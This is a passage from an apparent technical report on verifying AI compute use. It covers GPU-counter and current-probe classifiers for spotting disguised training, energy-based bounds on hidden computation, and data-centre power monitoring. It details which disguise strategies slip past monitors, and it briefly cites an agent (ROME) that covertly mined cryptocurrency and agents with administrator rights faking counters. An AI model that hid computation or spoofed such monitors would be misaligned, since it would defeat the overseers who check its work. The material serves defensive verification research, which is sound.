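Sampling also delays the alarm. If every response from a server leaks data but the owner replays only 1% of them, the server will have sent about 26,000 responses before the alarm sounds. At 400 tokens per response and 0.03 bits per token, about 39 kilobytes will have leaked, a negligible part of the weights but enough to hold more than a thousand encryption keys.

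## Identifying what a GPU is running from its counters and electrical current

A GPU's activity and power draw rise and fall with the steps of its computation. If the scheduler's records are missing, these readings can often show whether the GPU was training a model, using one for inference or doing something else. They can help detect a training run on data stored on site, which sends almost nothing over the network and produces no customer answers to replay.

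### Why training and inference look different

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh et al., 2026) recorded the power draw of individual GPUs ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. In fine-tuning, each forward pass caused a short burst of high power. The backward pass took longer and its power varied more, because a typical layer needs two matrix multiplications in the backward pass and only one in the forward. This pattern repeated throughout the run. When the program saved a checkpoint, computation mostly paused and power dropped.

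An inference server also works in cycles, but its cycles follow customers' requests. The GPU first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer token by token and spends much of that time fetching data from memory. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a GPU draws 80–90% of its rated power while processing the prompt and 40–60% while generating the answer. On a busy server, power therefore swings between these levels without the regular deep drops that checkpoints cause.

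Non-AI work can produce yet another power pattern. *Minos* (2026) compared a language model answering requests with LSMS, a scientific program, on the same type of AMD GPU. The language model caused power spikes throughout the run. Only one step of LSMS used the GPU, so the GPU was nearly idle most of the time, at about 170 watts, with occasional large bursts.

Average power alone is a poor guide to the type of work. Wang and colleagues found that a heavier load raises power only until the GPU reaches its power limit, after which the work takes longer. A busy inference server and a training run can both stay near that limit. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap in the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, where 101 of 286 inference set-ups fell within the range typical of training. The timing of rises and falls in power is more informative.

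### From readings to a label

A classifier is a program that sorts examples into categories. To classify GPU work, it divides the readings into windows of, say, 30 seconds and calculates numbers called features from each window. Simple features include the average and spread of each counter, while others describe timing. For example, if power dips every five seconds, the readings closely match a copy of themselves shifted by five seconds, and the strength of that match can be a feature.

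Rahman and Tajdari use random forests of several hundred decision trees, as do Gargiulo and Kulp. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varies by more than 10%, and ends with a label. The software fits each tree to a different random sample of labelled examples, so that the trees' errors differ, and then combines their labels into a score for how likely the window is to contain training. A regulator looking for secret training might act on a low score, while a cloud provider that doesn't want to disturb innocent customers would wait for a higher one.

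Both teams use two forests in sequence, the first to separate AI from other work and the second to separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari calculate 166 features per window, but their second forest doesn't use the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed, because it might otherwise learn only how many watts a particular GPU model draws.

### Earlier work on hidden mining

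The team that built the ROME agent noticed its cryptocurrency mining through network traffic, but researchers had already detected mining from physical signals. Mining software repeats one short calculation indefinitely, so the signals it produces are unusually regular. *Cryptomining cannot Change its Spots* (Gangwal and Conti, 2019) used an ordinary smartphone's magnetic sensor to recognise mining on two laptops without logging in to them. Its classifier reached an F1 score of 87%, where 100% means no missed or false detections. *Detecting covert cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2020) instead used performance counters inside the processor, and classified mining almost perfectly from only five seconds of data.

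Those two studies mainly concerned ordinary processors. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the magnetic method to GPUs, using a $3 sensor on the outside of the computer's case. On one GPU model, mining produced a distinct peak at about 1.5 kHz, which vanished when the team removed either the calculations or the memory reads from the mining program. Across 14 GPU models, the average detection rate was over 98% and the false-alarm rate was below 0.7%. The sensor had no network connection, so a remote attacker with full control of the computer could not switch it off.

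A simple software monitor, described in Tanana (2024), *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, did less well. It applied thresholds to readings such as GPU load and memory use. It found 8 of 10 mining set-ups, missing two that were disguised, and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, a benchmark that also loads the GPU heavily. Training and inference run the same models and share the forward pass, so telling the two apart is probably harder than finding undisguised mining.

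### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, mining, rendering and idle time. With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a GPU was training a model, with a detection rate (recall) of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. With five-second windows, its accuracy was 98.15%.

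Most of the test runs were training, but training is rare on many real clusters. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 windows contain training. At the measured rates, the classifier would flag about 99 of them and 303 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in four would be correct. Waiting for several flagged windows, as Kimpson does, helps if the errors are scattered, but much less if the classifier consistently mistakes one permitted program for training. An owner can look for such programs in advance by testing the classifier on each permitted program.

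Disguised training is a harder test. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise and improved the classifier in response. A classifier fitted only to ordinary work detected from none to all of the disguised training, depending on the family. After they added examples of a family to the fitting data, the classifier detected all the disguised training from that family.

A real cheater might invent something new, so the team also left each family out of the fitting data in turn and tested the classifier on it. Detection averaged 95.2% across the 18 families in which the cheater could not inspect the classifier. Some families had weaker results, including 59% for one and 80% for another, and a cheater who could experiment would choose one of those.

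In the other two families, the cheater could inspect an earlier version of the classifier, which detected as little as 6% of the disguised training. An improved version, trained without examples from the family being tested, detected 87% of one and 43% of the other. Rahman and Tajdari compare the cheater's access to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, which they consider a disaster scenario. But they released their classifier, so any cheater can study it. Publication lets other researchers find its weaknesses, but a regulator would be wise to train its own version and keep it secret.

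The classifier did best on disguised training that used several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because large models need many GPUs, and the data they have to exchange leaves further traces. However, the largest test used eight GPUs in one machine, while a large training run can use thousands across many machines. The tests also left out some common workloads, such as inference servers with many simultaneous users.

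### Moving to a different GPU

A verifier may not have examples from every type of chip it monitors. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier to one data-centre GPU model and tested it on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%. Classifiers fitted to a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs, which can be worse than chance for a yes-or-no question.

Variety in the fitting data largely solved the problem. A classifier fitted to eight of the nine GPU models was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because the team ran many of the same programs on several GPUs, so the fitting data probably included the programs used in the test. The result is good evidence that a classifier can work on a new NVIDIA GPU, but weaker evidence that it can work when the software is also new. The team did not test chips from other manufacturers, such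 as AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs.

### How good the power counter is

Power is one of the most useful of the nine counters, but the built-in sensor has gaps. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, compared the sensor with an external meter and found an error of about ±5%, rather than the ±5 watts NVIDIA claims. On A100 and H100 GPUs, the sensor measured power for only 25% of the running time. Repeated runs of one short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of the program the sensor measured.

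*PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA GPUs update their power reading only about ten times a second, so reading the counter more often has limited benefit. A phase that lasts a few hundredths of a second can easily go unrecorded. The high accuracy in Rahman and Tajdari's tests suggests that these gaps matter little over 30 seconds of ordinary work, but they could matter more if someone disguises training.

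An external meter can reveal activity that the GPU counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to measure a desktop computer's power draw during 49 of their workloads. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the whole computer drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU reported. With some of the disguises, the difference rose to 180–230 watts because the computer's main processor was also under heavy load.

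### A probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a sensor that the operator's software can't influence. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the changing magnetic field around a cable, to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200. The probe recorded ten million readings a second, in five-second windows. It responds only to changes in current, so it can help identify what the GPU is running but can't measure the total energy used.

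The team made 930 ordinary recordings. Of these, 680 covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and the other 250 covered non-AI work and an idle GPU. The team then tested the classifier on recordings of models that had not been used to fit it. It labelled 97% of them correctly as training, inference or non-AI work. Labelling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time.

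Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kHz, so a much slower recorder would be enough. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, the lowest rate the team tried. At two bytes per reading, this rate would produce 6.6 gigabytes a day for each GPU, compared with 1.7 terabytes at the full rate.

A slower recorder might also be easier for operators to accept, because less detailed recordings would probably reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from GPUs to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks, so an operator could reasonably worry that a verifier's probe would expose trade secrets.

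The team then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four strategies. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals across the 17 models.

| Strategy | Detected after fitting to ordinary work only | Detected after also fitting to the other three strategies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% |
| C | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| D, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

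The classifier's features summarise the whole five seconds, so a brief event barely changes them. The added rule checks for the short dip in current that an optimiser update causes, and uses the dip's frequencies to distinguish it from an idle moment. The team introduced this rule to deal with strategy D, so the 98% doesn't measure how well the monitor would detect an unanticipated strategy. They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on the ordinary recordings used for calibration, but it did add some on recordings kept out of the calibration.

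Checking more windows may not make up for a low detection rate in each one. The wide interval for strategy D suggests that detection varied greatly between models, and a model missed in one window may well be missed in the next. If windows were independent, a 48% detection rate would mean only about a 0.14% chance (0.52^10) of missing the cheater ten times in a row.

The study has two other important limits. It used a single GPU, and its inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, whereas real servers also generate answers. Kimpson recorded answer generation too, and fitted the same type of two-stage classifier without examples of the kind of disguise he wanted to test. It detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training. This partly addresses the gap in the inference recordings, but Kimpson also used only one GPU, an H200, and his model had only 168 million weights.

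The accuracy of any such classifier depends on how well its training examples represent what a cheater will do, so Kimpson's main method instead compares the GPU's electrical current with recordings of the declared work.

### What disguise costs the cheater

Disguise also slows training. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, the strategies reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. At those speeds, a 30-day run would take about 42 to 97 days on the same GPUs. The cheater would have to hide the run for longer or find more GPUs, and either would create more opportunities for detection.

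Rahman and Tajdari argue that such slowdowns make disguise uneconomic for the largest training runs. That seems plausible for a company racing competitors, but a government that badly wanted a particular model might accept the delay. The slowdown would hardly deter someone running a small job. If disguised, the forty-minute fine-tuning job on customer-support tickets would take between 56 minutes and a little over two hours.

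### Which method survives which loss

The best method depends on what has happened to the primary telemetry. The table also includes a method that Monfared, Ganji and colleagues propose, in which a verifier sends test calculations to the GPU and times the answers.

| | GPU counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Magnetic sensor (Xiao and colleagues) | Timed calculations (Monfared and colleagues) |
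|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the reading | The host's administrator | The probe's owner | The sensor's owner | The verifier, who measures the time |
| Access needed | Software on the host | The GPU's supply cable | The outside of the computer | Permission to run work on the GPU |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 38,400 | One per test |
| Hardware tested | Nine NVIDIA models | One H200 | 14 GPU models, for mining only | GPUs with specialised matrix units |
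| Works if job logs are missing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but shows only that the GPU is busy |
| Works if the host's software stops | No | Yes, with its own recorder and power | Yes, with its own recorder and power | No |
| Works if the host is dishonest | No | Yes, if the operator can't reach the probe | Yes, against remote attackers | Partly |

GPU counters are a good replacement for missing job logs when the owner trusts the host. Suppose a cloud provider's scheduler loses an afternoon of records. If the provider kept the counters, it could run the classifier on them and find that one GPU was probably training a model from 14:00 to 14:40. The provider would still need other evidence, such as login records, to learn who started the job.

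The same readings are of little use if the host is untrusted, because its software can report false values. For example, an operator, or an agent that gained administrator rights on the host, could replay the counters from a permitted inference job while the GPU trained a secret model.

Rahman and Tajdari are explicit that their results assume honest counters. For a cloud provider watching a tenant, they assume that the tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system. For a regulator watching an operator, they call for three protections:

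- The operator must not be able to alter the counters before the monitoring program reads them.
- The hardware must sign the readings, and the verifier must be able to recognise old readings that someone sends again.
- The machine must check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program or its classifier.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that current chips lack such safeguards, since even the H100 has no built-in log that resists tampering. An external probe avoids this weakness, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to need its own protection against tampering and probably continuous on-site inspection. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs would also need up to 1,000 probes, or a sampling plan that the operator can't predict.

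Monfared and colleagues propose timed calculations that would need neither the counters nor the probes. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh calculation at a random time, checks the answer and measures how long the GPU took. Large matrix multiplications are suitable because a slower chip or a distant computer would have difficulty finishing them in time. Another test measures how quickly the GPU can read a large block of data, which shows whether the data is in its own memory. If other work is using the chip, the answers tend to arrive late.

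Monfared and colleagues describe these measurements as rough indicators, not proof. The tests use power and computing time that the operator could otherwise sell, and they provide no information about the periods between tests. Either a secret training run or a permitted inference job could delay an answer, so this method is better suited to checking a claim that a GPU is idle than to identifying what it is running.

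## Estimating how much computation ran from energy use

A classifier can show that a GPU was training a model, but not how much computation the training used. The amount matters because some rules depend on it. Kimpson and colleagues cite a US executive order that temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (mostly additions and multiplications). A company may also want to know whether its GPUs did more work than anyone asked for.

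*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) defines compute accounting as estimating how much computation a cloud customer used, and notes that providers can do this with data they already have for billing. To verify an agreement, Baker and colleagues then compare the estimated total with the declared work to see how much computation remains unexplained.

### A ledger of chip-hours

Suppose a company has 1,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs, an older data-centre chip, for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. It declares one training run that used 600,000 chip-hours and reports that the GPUs were idle for the other 120,000.

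The verifier first needs to know that all 1,000 GPUs are there and working. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were meant to see non-working replicas in place of the missing servers. A ledger would record chip-hours for the replicas while the real GPUs ran elsewhere. A power meter on each server would help, because a replica that does no computing shouldn't draw as much power as a busy GPU.

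Next, the verifier can check whether the declared run needed 600,000 chip-hours. Training a conventional language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. If the company trained a model with 21 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, it needed about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At that speed, it would perform 6.7 × 10²³ operations in 600,000 hours. The run's utilisation, the share of the hardware's peak speed it achieved, was therefore about 37%.

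Regulators already rely on both parts of this comparison. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that AI companies may estimate training compute either by tracking GPU use or by calculating operations from the model's architecture. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's research centre, notes that the calculation is harder for complex architectures.

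A utilisation of 37% is plausible but doesn't prove that the declaration is honest. Baker and colleagues say that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and that about 50% is common in training. They suggest crediting the operator only with the hours that an efficient run would have needed. At 50% utilisation, the declared run accounts for 449,000 chip-hours and leaves 151,000 unexplained, in addition to the 120,000 reported as idle. This rule stops an operator from claiming inefficiency to hide other work, but it also casts suspicion on an honest operator whose software is slow. Baker and colleagues would reduce these false alarms by assuming a utilisation that engineers can achieve in practice, and by helping the operator to reach it.

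Training software complicates the count because it often recalculates intermediate results to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier allows for the extra 50% and the operator didn't need it, the operator could use it for undeclared work. The two sides could agree on a maximum ratio of performed to declared operations, but banning recalculation would make training much less efficient. An operator might also overstate the computation in its declared jobs. Baker and colleagues propose checking for duplicate jobs and unnecessary code, and expect the code check to be harder.

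### Adding the electricity meter

The ledger so far relies on the company's word that the GPUs were idle for 120,000 hours. Energy use offers a way to check this. Suppose each GPU draws 350 watts while training and 80 watts while idle. The declared run should then use 210,000 kilowatt-hours and the idle GPUs 9,600, for a total of 219,600. If the GPUs spent those 120,000 hours on secret training at the same power as the declared run, the total would be 252,000, about 15% higher. An ordinary electricity meter could easily measure that difference.

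However, the check only works if the verifier knows that the declared run draws 350 watts per GPU. If it draws 296 watts instead, the total with the secret training is 219,600 kilowatt-hours, the same as the verifier expected from the declared run alone.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a verifier may only be able to infer a "menu of options" from an energy reading, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running inference. The operator would then have to show the results of one of the options. Baker and colleagues would also reject sets of explanations that make poor use of the servers. Suppose one server's reading is consistent with 100 units of computation if it was training or 200 if it was running inference, while another's is consistent with 200 for training or 100 for inference. An operator that declared the 100-unit option for both would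 account for only 200 units, although the same readings are consistent with 400.

### Why an operation has no fixed energy cost

A chip's power draw has two parts:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead includes leakage current, cooling and everything else that draws power whether or not the chip is computing. The energy per operation comes mainly from charging and discharging circuits, and depends on how many circuits switch, how large they are and the square of the supply voltage. Operations tend to use more energy at higher clock speeds because chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock doesn't raise the energy per operation, because the chip completes more operations in the same time.

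Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an A100 by running the same matrix multiplication in 60 versions, one for each combination of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. They knew the exact number of operations from the size of the matrices.

| What varies | Most expensive compared with cheapest | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 times | Measured |
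| Values in the data | 1.88 times | Measured |
| Whether data sit on the chip or in main memory | 1.04 times | Measured |
| Voltage, which follows clock speed | About 1.5 times | Estimated from chip physics |

Number format has the largest effect because multiplying long numbers requires more circuitry than multiplying short ones. Data values matter because a circuit uses energy when a bit changes, so a matrix of zeros takes little energy to process. Memory has a small effect here, but would probably have a larger one for work that fetches more data per operation. Across all 60 versions, energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), a 25-fold difference. Within one 16-bit format, it still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

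The overhead varied too. The team measured the idle GPU's power draw 25 times, in conditions from a cold start to just after heavy work, and recorded between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. With a 5% measurement error allowed in each direction, the uncertainty was 41.2 watts.

### Deriving the hidden-compute bound

These ranges give the hidden-compute bound, β, an upper limit on the undeclared computation that an energy reading can't rule out. Kimpson and colleagues express it as a fraction of the machine's capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform in the same period at peak speed in the declared number format. They assume that the meter is perfect and that someone has separately confirmed that the declared work ran in the declared format.

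The derivation uses these quantities:

- D is the number of declared operations, H the number of hidden ones and M the machine's capacity.
- d_max and d_min are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation.
- k is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.
- ΔP is the uncertainty in the overhead, in watts.
- F is the peak number of operations per second in the declared format, and T is the length of the period, so M = F × T.

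An honest operator might use as much as d_max for every declared operation and have the highest overhead. The verifier therefore can't raise an alarm until the energy exceeds that level. A dishonest operator whose declared work costs only d_min, and whose overhead is at its lowest, has energy to spare:

spare energy = (d_max − d_min) × D + ΔP × T

Dividing this by k gives the largest number of hidden operations that the spare energy can pay for. Dividing again by M expresses it as a fraction of capacity:

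H/M ≤ s × h + b

Here h = D/M is the declared utilisation, s = (d_max − d_min)/k, and b = ΔP/(k × F). The limit rises with h because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work should have used.

The hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the period, leaving at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, then:

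H/M ≤ γ × (1 − h)

This limit falls as h rises, because a busier machine has less time left. Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. It is largest where they are equal. Setting s × h + b equal to γ × (1 − h) gives h* = (γ − b)/(s + γ), and putting that value into either limit gives the worst case:

β* = γ × (s + b)/(s + γ)

The formula applies when b is smaller than γ. If the overhead is so uncertain that b exceeds γ, energy use gives no useful upper limit on the amount of hidden work, and β* equals γ.

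### The result for an A100

For 16-bit declared work, d_min is 1.10 and d_max is 2.19 picojoules. To find k, Kimpson and colleagues ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second window, added increasing amounts of further work and measured how much the total energy rose. They measured the increase because extra operations don't add to the overhead, which the GPU draws anyway. The cheapest extra operations, in an 8-bit format, cost at least 0.51 picojoules each. The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion in the 8-bit format, so γ = 2. The other values follow:

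s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W/(0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 41.2/159 ≈ 0.26

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

The worst case occurs when declared work runs at 131 trillion operations a second, about 42% of the machine's capacity of 312 trillion. These operations could draw anywhere from 204 to 389 watts, depending on the energy used per operation and the overhead. If they draw only 204 watts, the 185-watt difference could power about 361 trillion hidden 8-bit operations a second, or 1.16 times the 312 trillion figure. The hidden operations would also fill the time the declared work left free.

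The value of β can exceed 1 because it compares the hidden work with the GPU's capacity in 16-bit operations, while the hidden operations are 8-bit and run twice as fast. The GPU can complete more 8-bit operations in 58% of the period than 16-bit operations in all of it.

Kimpson and colleagues don't consider 8-bit training a viable way to build a frontier model, so they also calculated the bound for hidden work done in 16-bit. Using 16-bit operations removes the speed advantage (γ = 1) and raises k to 0.76 picojoules. The worst case falls to 0.66, probably the more relevant figure for a verifier looking for a secret frontier training run.

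A GPU that averaged less than the 204-watt minimum couldn't have completed the declared work under the measured conditions. A meter can therefore provide evidence that a declaration was exaggerated, even when it can't rule out hidden work.

### How much work passed the test

The bound assumes that declared work, hidden work and overhead all use the least energy possible at the same moment. A real GPU may not achieve this, so β* could overstate the danger. To find out how much work can definitely be hidden, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of ten-second tests on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work, but one also did hidden work. The hidden work counted as undetected if that run's energy stayed below the honest run's average plus three standard deviations.

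| Declared utilisation | Limit from energy | Limit from capacity | β | Hidden work that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 15% | 0.58 | 1.70 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 21.6% | 0.72 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 | Not tested |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Not tested |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Not tested |

The largest hidden load that didn't trigger the alarm was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, and the repetition that used the most energy was less than 1% below the alarm level. The team couldn't test utilisations above about 24%, because their programs ran below the published peak speeds and the work no longer fitted into ten seconds. The true worst case for this kind of GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Using the peak speeds the team's programs achieved, instead of the published ones, would lower the upper figure to 0.91.

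Even 0.41 is a serious weakness, because a verifier with only an energy reading and a confirmed number format could miss undeclared work equal to about two-fifths of the machine's capacity.

### Re-running the declared work

The bound is high mainly because the verifier is uncertain how much energy the declared operations use. It can reduce this uncertainty by running part of the declared work on its own GPUs and measuring the energy used.

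For a training run, Scher and Thiergart suggest that the operator keep a registry of saved checkpoints, the training data, the settings and the random seed. The verifier can then repeat short segments in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that each segment leads from one checkpoint to the next. This shows whether the declared training took place, which the verifier otherwise has to assume when calculating the energy bound. Measuring power during the same test shows how much energy the training uses with the real data, so the verifier no longer has to allow for every kind of data the operator might have used.

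The verifier should choose the segments at random, because energy use can differ between phases of a run. If energy use varies between segments with a standard deviation of 5%, the average of 25 independent segments has a standard error of 1%, so the verifier needs to repeat only a small part of a long run.

Re-running requires giving the verifier access to code, data and weights, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected the method to need one to five years of development. Results can also differ slightly between GPUs, although Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which these differences were small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

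Energy costs differ between GPUs too. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their cost measurements on three more A100s and found that the results agreed to within 2–3%. To be cautious, they allow a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. This replaces the earlier range of 1.09 picojoules, so s falls from 2.14 to about 0.10:

β* = 2 × (0.10 + 0.26)/(0.10 + 2) ≈ 0.34

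If the verifier used GPUs from another manufacturer, the difference might be closer to 0.2 picojoules, which would raise β* to about 0.54. Kimpson and colleagues didn't measure this case.

The figure of 0.34 also requires the verifier to know the operator's clock speed. Otherwise the operator's GPU might run at a different voltage from the verifier's, and the energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5. β* would then stay close to 1, and re-running would hardly improve the energy estimate. In principle, the chip could provide a trustworthy record of its clock speed, the data centre could lock the speed, or an antenna near the rack could measure it from the chip's radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues judge that none of these methods is ready for use against an operator that may cheat.

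### Getting below a tenth of capacity

The remaining reductions come from assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the GPU. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted most of its calculations to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. In two configurations, the extra work used at least 2.53 and 3.16 picojoules per operation. If all hidden work uses at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, each spare joule can power about a fifth as many operations as before, and β* falls to 0.071.

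The team then left out the overhead measurements from cold, unused GPUs, because a GPU that is busy throughout the period and keeps its data in memory can't have overhead that low. This reduces the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts, and β* to 0.059.

Each row of the following table also includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | Effect | β* | Can an outside verifier meet it today? |
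|---|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in the declared format | Declared cost is 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 | Only with a reliable way to check the work |
| The verifier re-runs the work and knows the clock speed and memory use | Uncertainty in declared cost falls to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | No, because it can't reliably observe the clock speed |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the tested language-model layer | Lowest hidden cost rises to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | No, for the same reason, and it can't check the hidden work |
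| The GPU was never in a cold, unused state | Overhead uncertainty falls to 31.3 W | 0.059 | No, because the earlier conditions still apply |

The assumption about hidden work deserves the most scepticism. It accounts for most of the fall from 0.34 to 0.059, yet it rests on two configurations of one layer from one model. Kimpson and colleagues say that other useful work might use less energy. More measurements could strengthen the evidence for the assumption, but the operator's declarations cannot confirm it.

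A developer monitoring its own agents is in a better position than an outside verifier because it can often fix the clock speed, choose the number format and run the job once under supervision to learn its normal energy use. If the fine-tuning job on customer-support tickets usually draws 300 watts for forty minutes, it uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours, and a later run that uses 0.3 needs an explanation. An agent with administrator rights might be able to change the clock speed or number format, so the developer should control those settings from outside the machine.

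### From single GPUs to a large cluster

All these measurements come from seven A100 GPUs, each tested on its own. The formula should apply to other chips, but the values of s, b and γ will differ.

The energy readings also came from a counter inside the GPU. This was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was trying to cheat, but a verifier would need an external meter. A meter on the power feed would also register electricity lost in power conversion or used for cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain and raise β. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, so the team used the 5% allowance from the documentation for much older GPUs. The platform didn't let the team set the clock speed, so an operator with full control of the clock speed might be able to hide more computation than the experiments suggest.

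The bound for a single GPU doesn't automatically apply to a cluster, because an operator can divide declared work unevenly among its machines. Kimpson and colleagues leave this problem open. Multiplying a cluster's total computation by the single-GPU values of β* still gives a rough idea of what they would mean at that scale. Running 100,000 A100s at peak speed for 90 days would produce about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If β* were 0.66, the operator could hide up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the 10²⁶ that triggered reporting under the US order. At 0.34, the hidden amount could reach 8 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. At 0.059, it could reach about 1.4 × 10²⁵, enough for a large model but well below the threshold.

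Kimpson and colleagues expect that combining energy readings with the timing of power changes, or with a separate measurement of clock speed, would leave less room for undeclared computation. The bound uses only total energy, but a real GPU can't change its power or clock speed arbitrarily fast, and hidden work has to fit into the time available.

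## Monitoring a whole data centre from its power supply and from outside

A verifier who can't put sensors on the chips or servers can use a single meter on the building's supply cable. If the meter records how power changes over time, and not just total energy, it can pick up the rhythm of a large training run. A building the operator never declared won't have such a meter, so outsiders have to rely on satellite images, electricity data and chip sales.

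### Why the power rises and falls

The once-a-second power cycle of a large training run arises because the training is synchronous, meaning all the GPUs finish a step and exchange results before any starts the next. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of data-centre power, computation fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% while the GPUs exchange results.

A meter at the building can register these drops because they happen together. If 10,000 GPUs each draw 200 watts less at the same moment, the building's power falls by 2 megawatts. If each GPU's power varied by 200 watts independently, most of the changes would cancel out, leaving a typical variation of about 200 × √10,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts. The power draw of inference servers tends to vary independently because each server handles its own changing mix of requests.

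A single GPU has no others to exchange results with, and on the one A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. The signal is therefore stronger in larger runs, which makes it useful to a verifier who is mainly concerned with those.

### Why a search at one frequency fails

The rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest GPU. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A run that completes one cycle a second (1 hertz, or Hz) might slow to one every 1.2 seconds (0.83 Hz).

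A five-minute recording is long enough to distinguish frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart. A steady rhythm concentrates its strength in a slot that wide and stands out clearly. If the rhythm drifts over a range of 0.1 Hz, its strength spreads across about 30 slots and may not stand out in any of them. In simulations, a standard fixed-frequency test detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm, 59% when the drift had a standard deviation of 0.1 Hz, and 23% when it was 0.4 Hz.

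### Following the rhythm with a Viterbi tracker

Kimpson and colleagues instead use the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best path through a series of uncertain measurements. Researchers already use it to follow wandering tones in sonar recordings and in searches for gravitational waves.

The tracker cuts the power recording into 16-second windows and starts a new one every eight seconds. Within each window, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Each frequency's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its strength to the median strength in that window. A score of 0 means the strength equals the median, and a score of 3 means it is about 20 times the median.

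The following invented example has only three frequencies and three windows:

| Frequency | Training, window 1 | Training, window 2 | Training, window 3 | Inference, window 1 | Inference, window 2 | Inference, window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 Hz | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.94 Hz | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.88 Hz | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A fixed-frequency search averages each row. For both training and inference, the best row is 0.94 Hz, with an average of 1, so the search doesn't distinguish the two.

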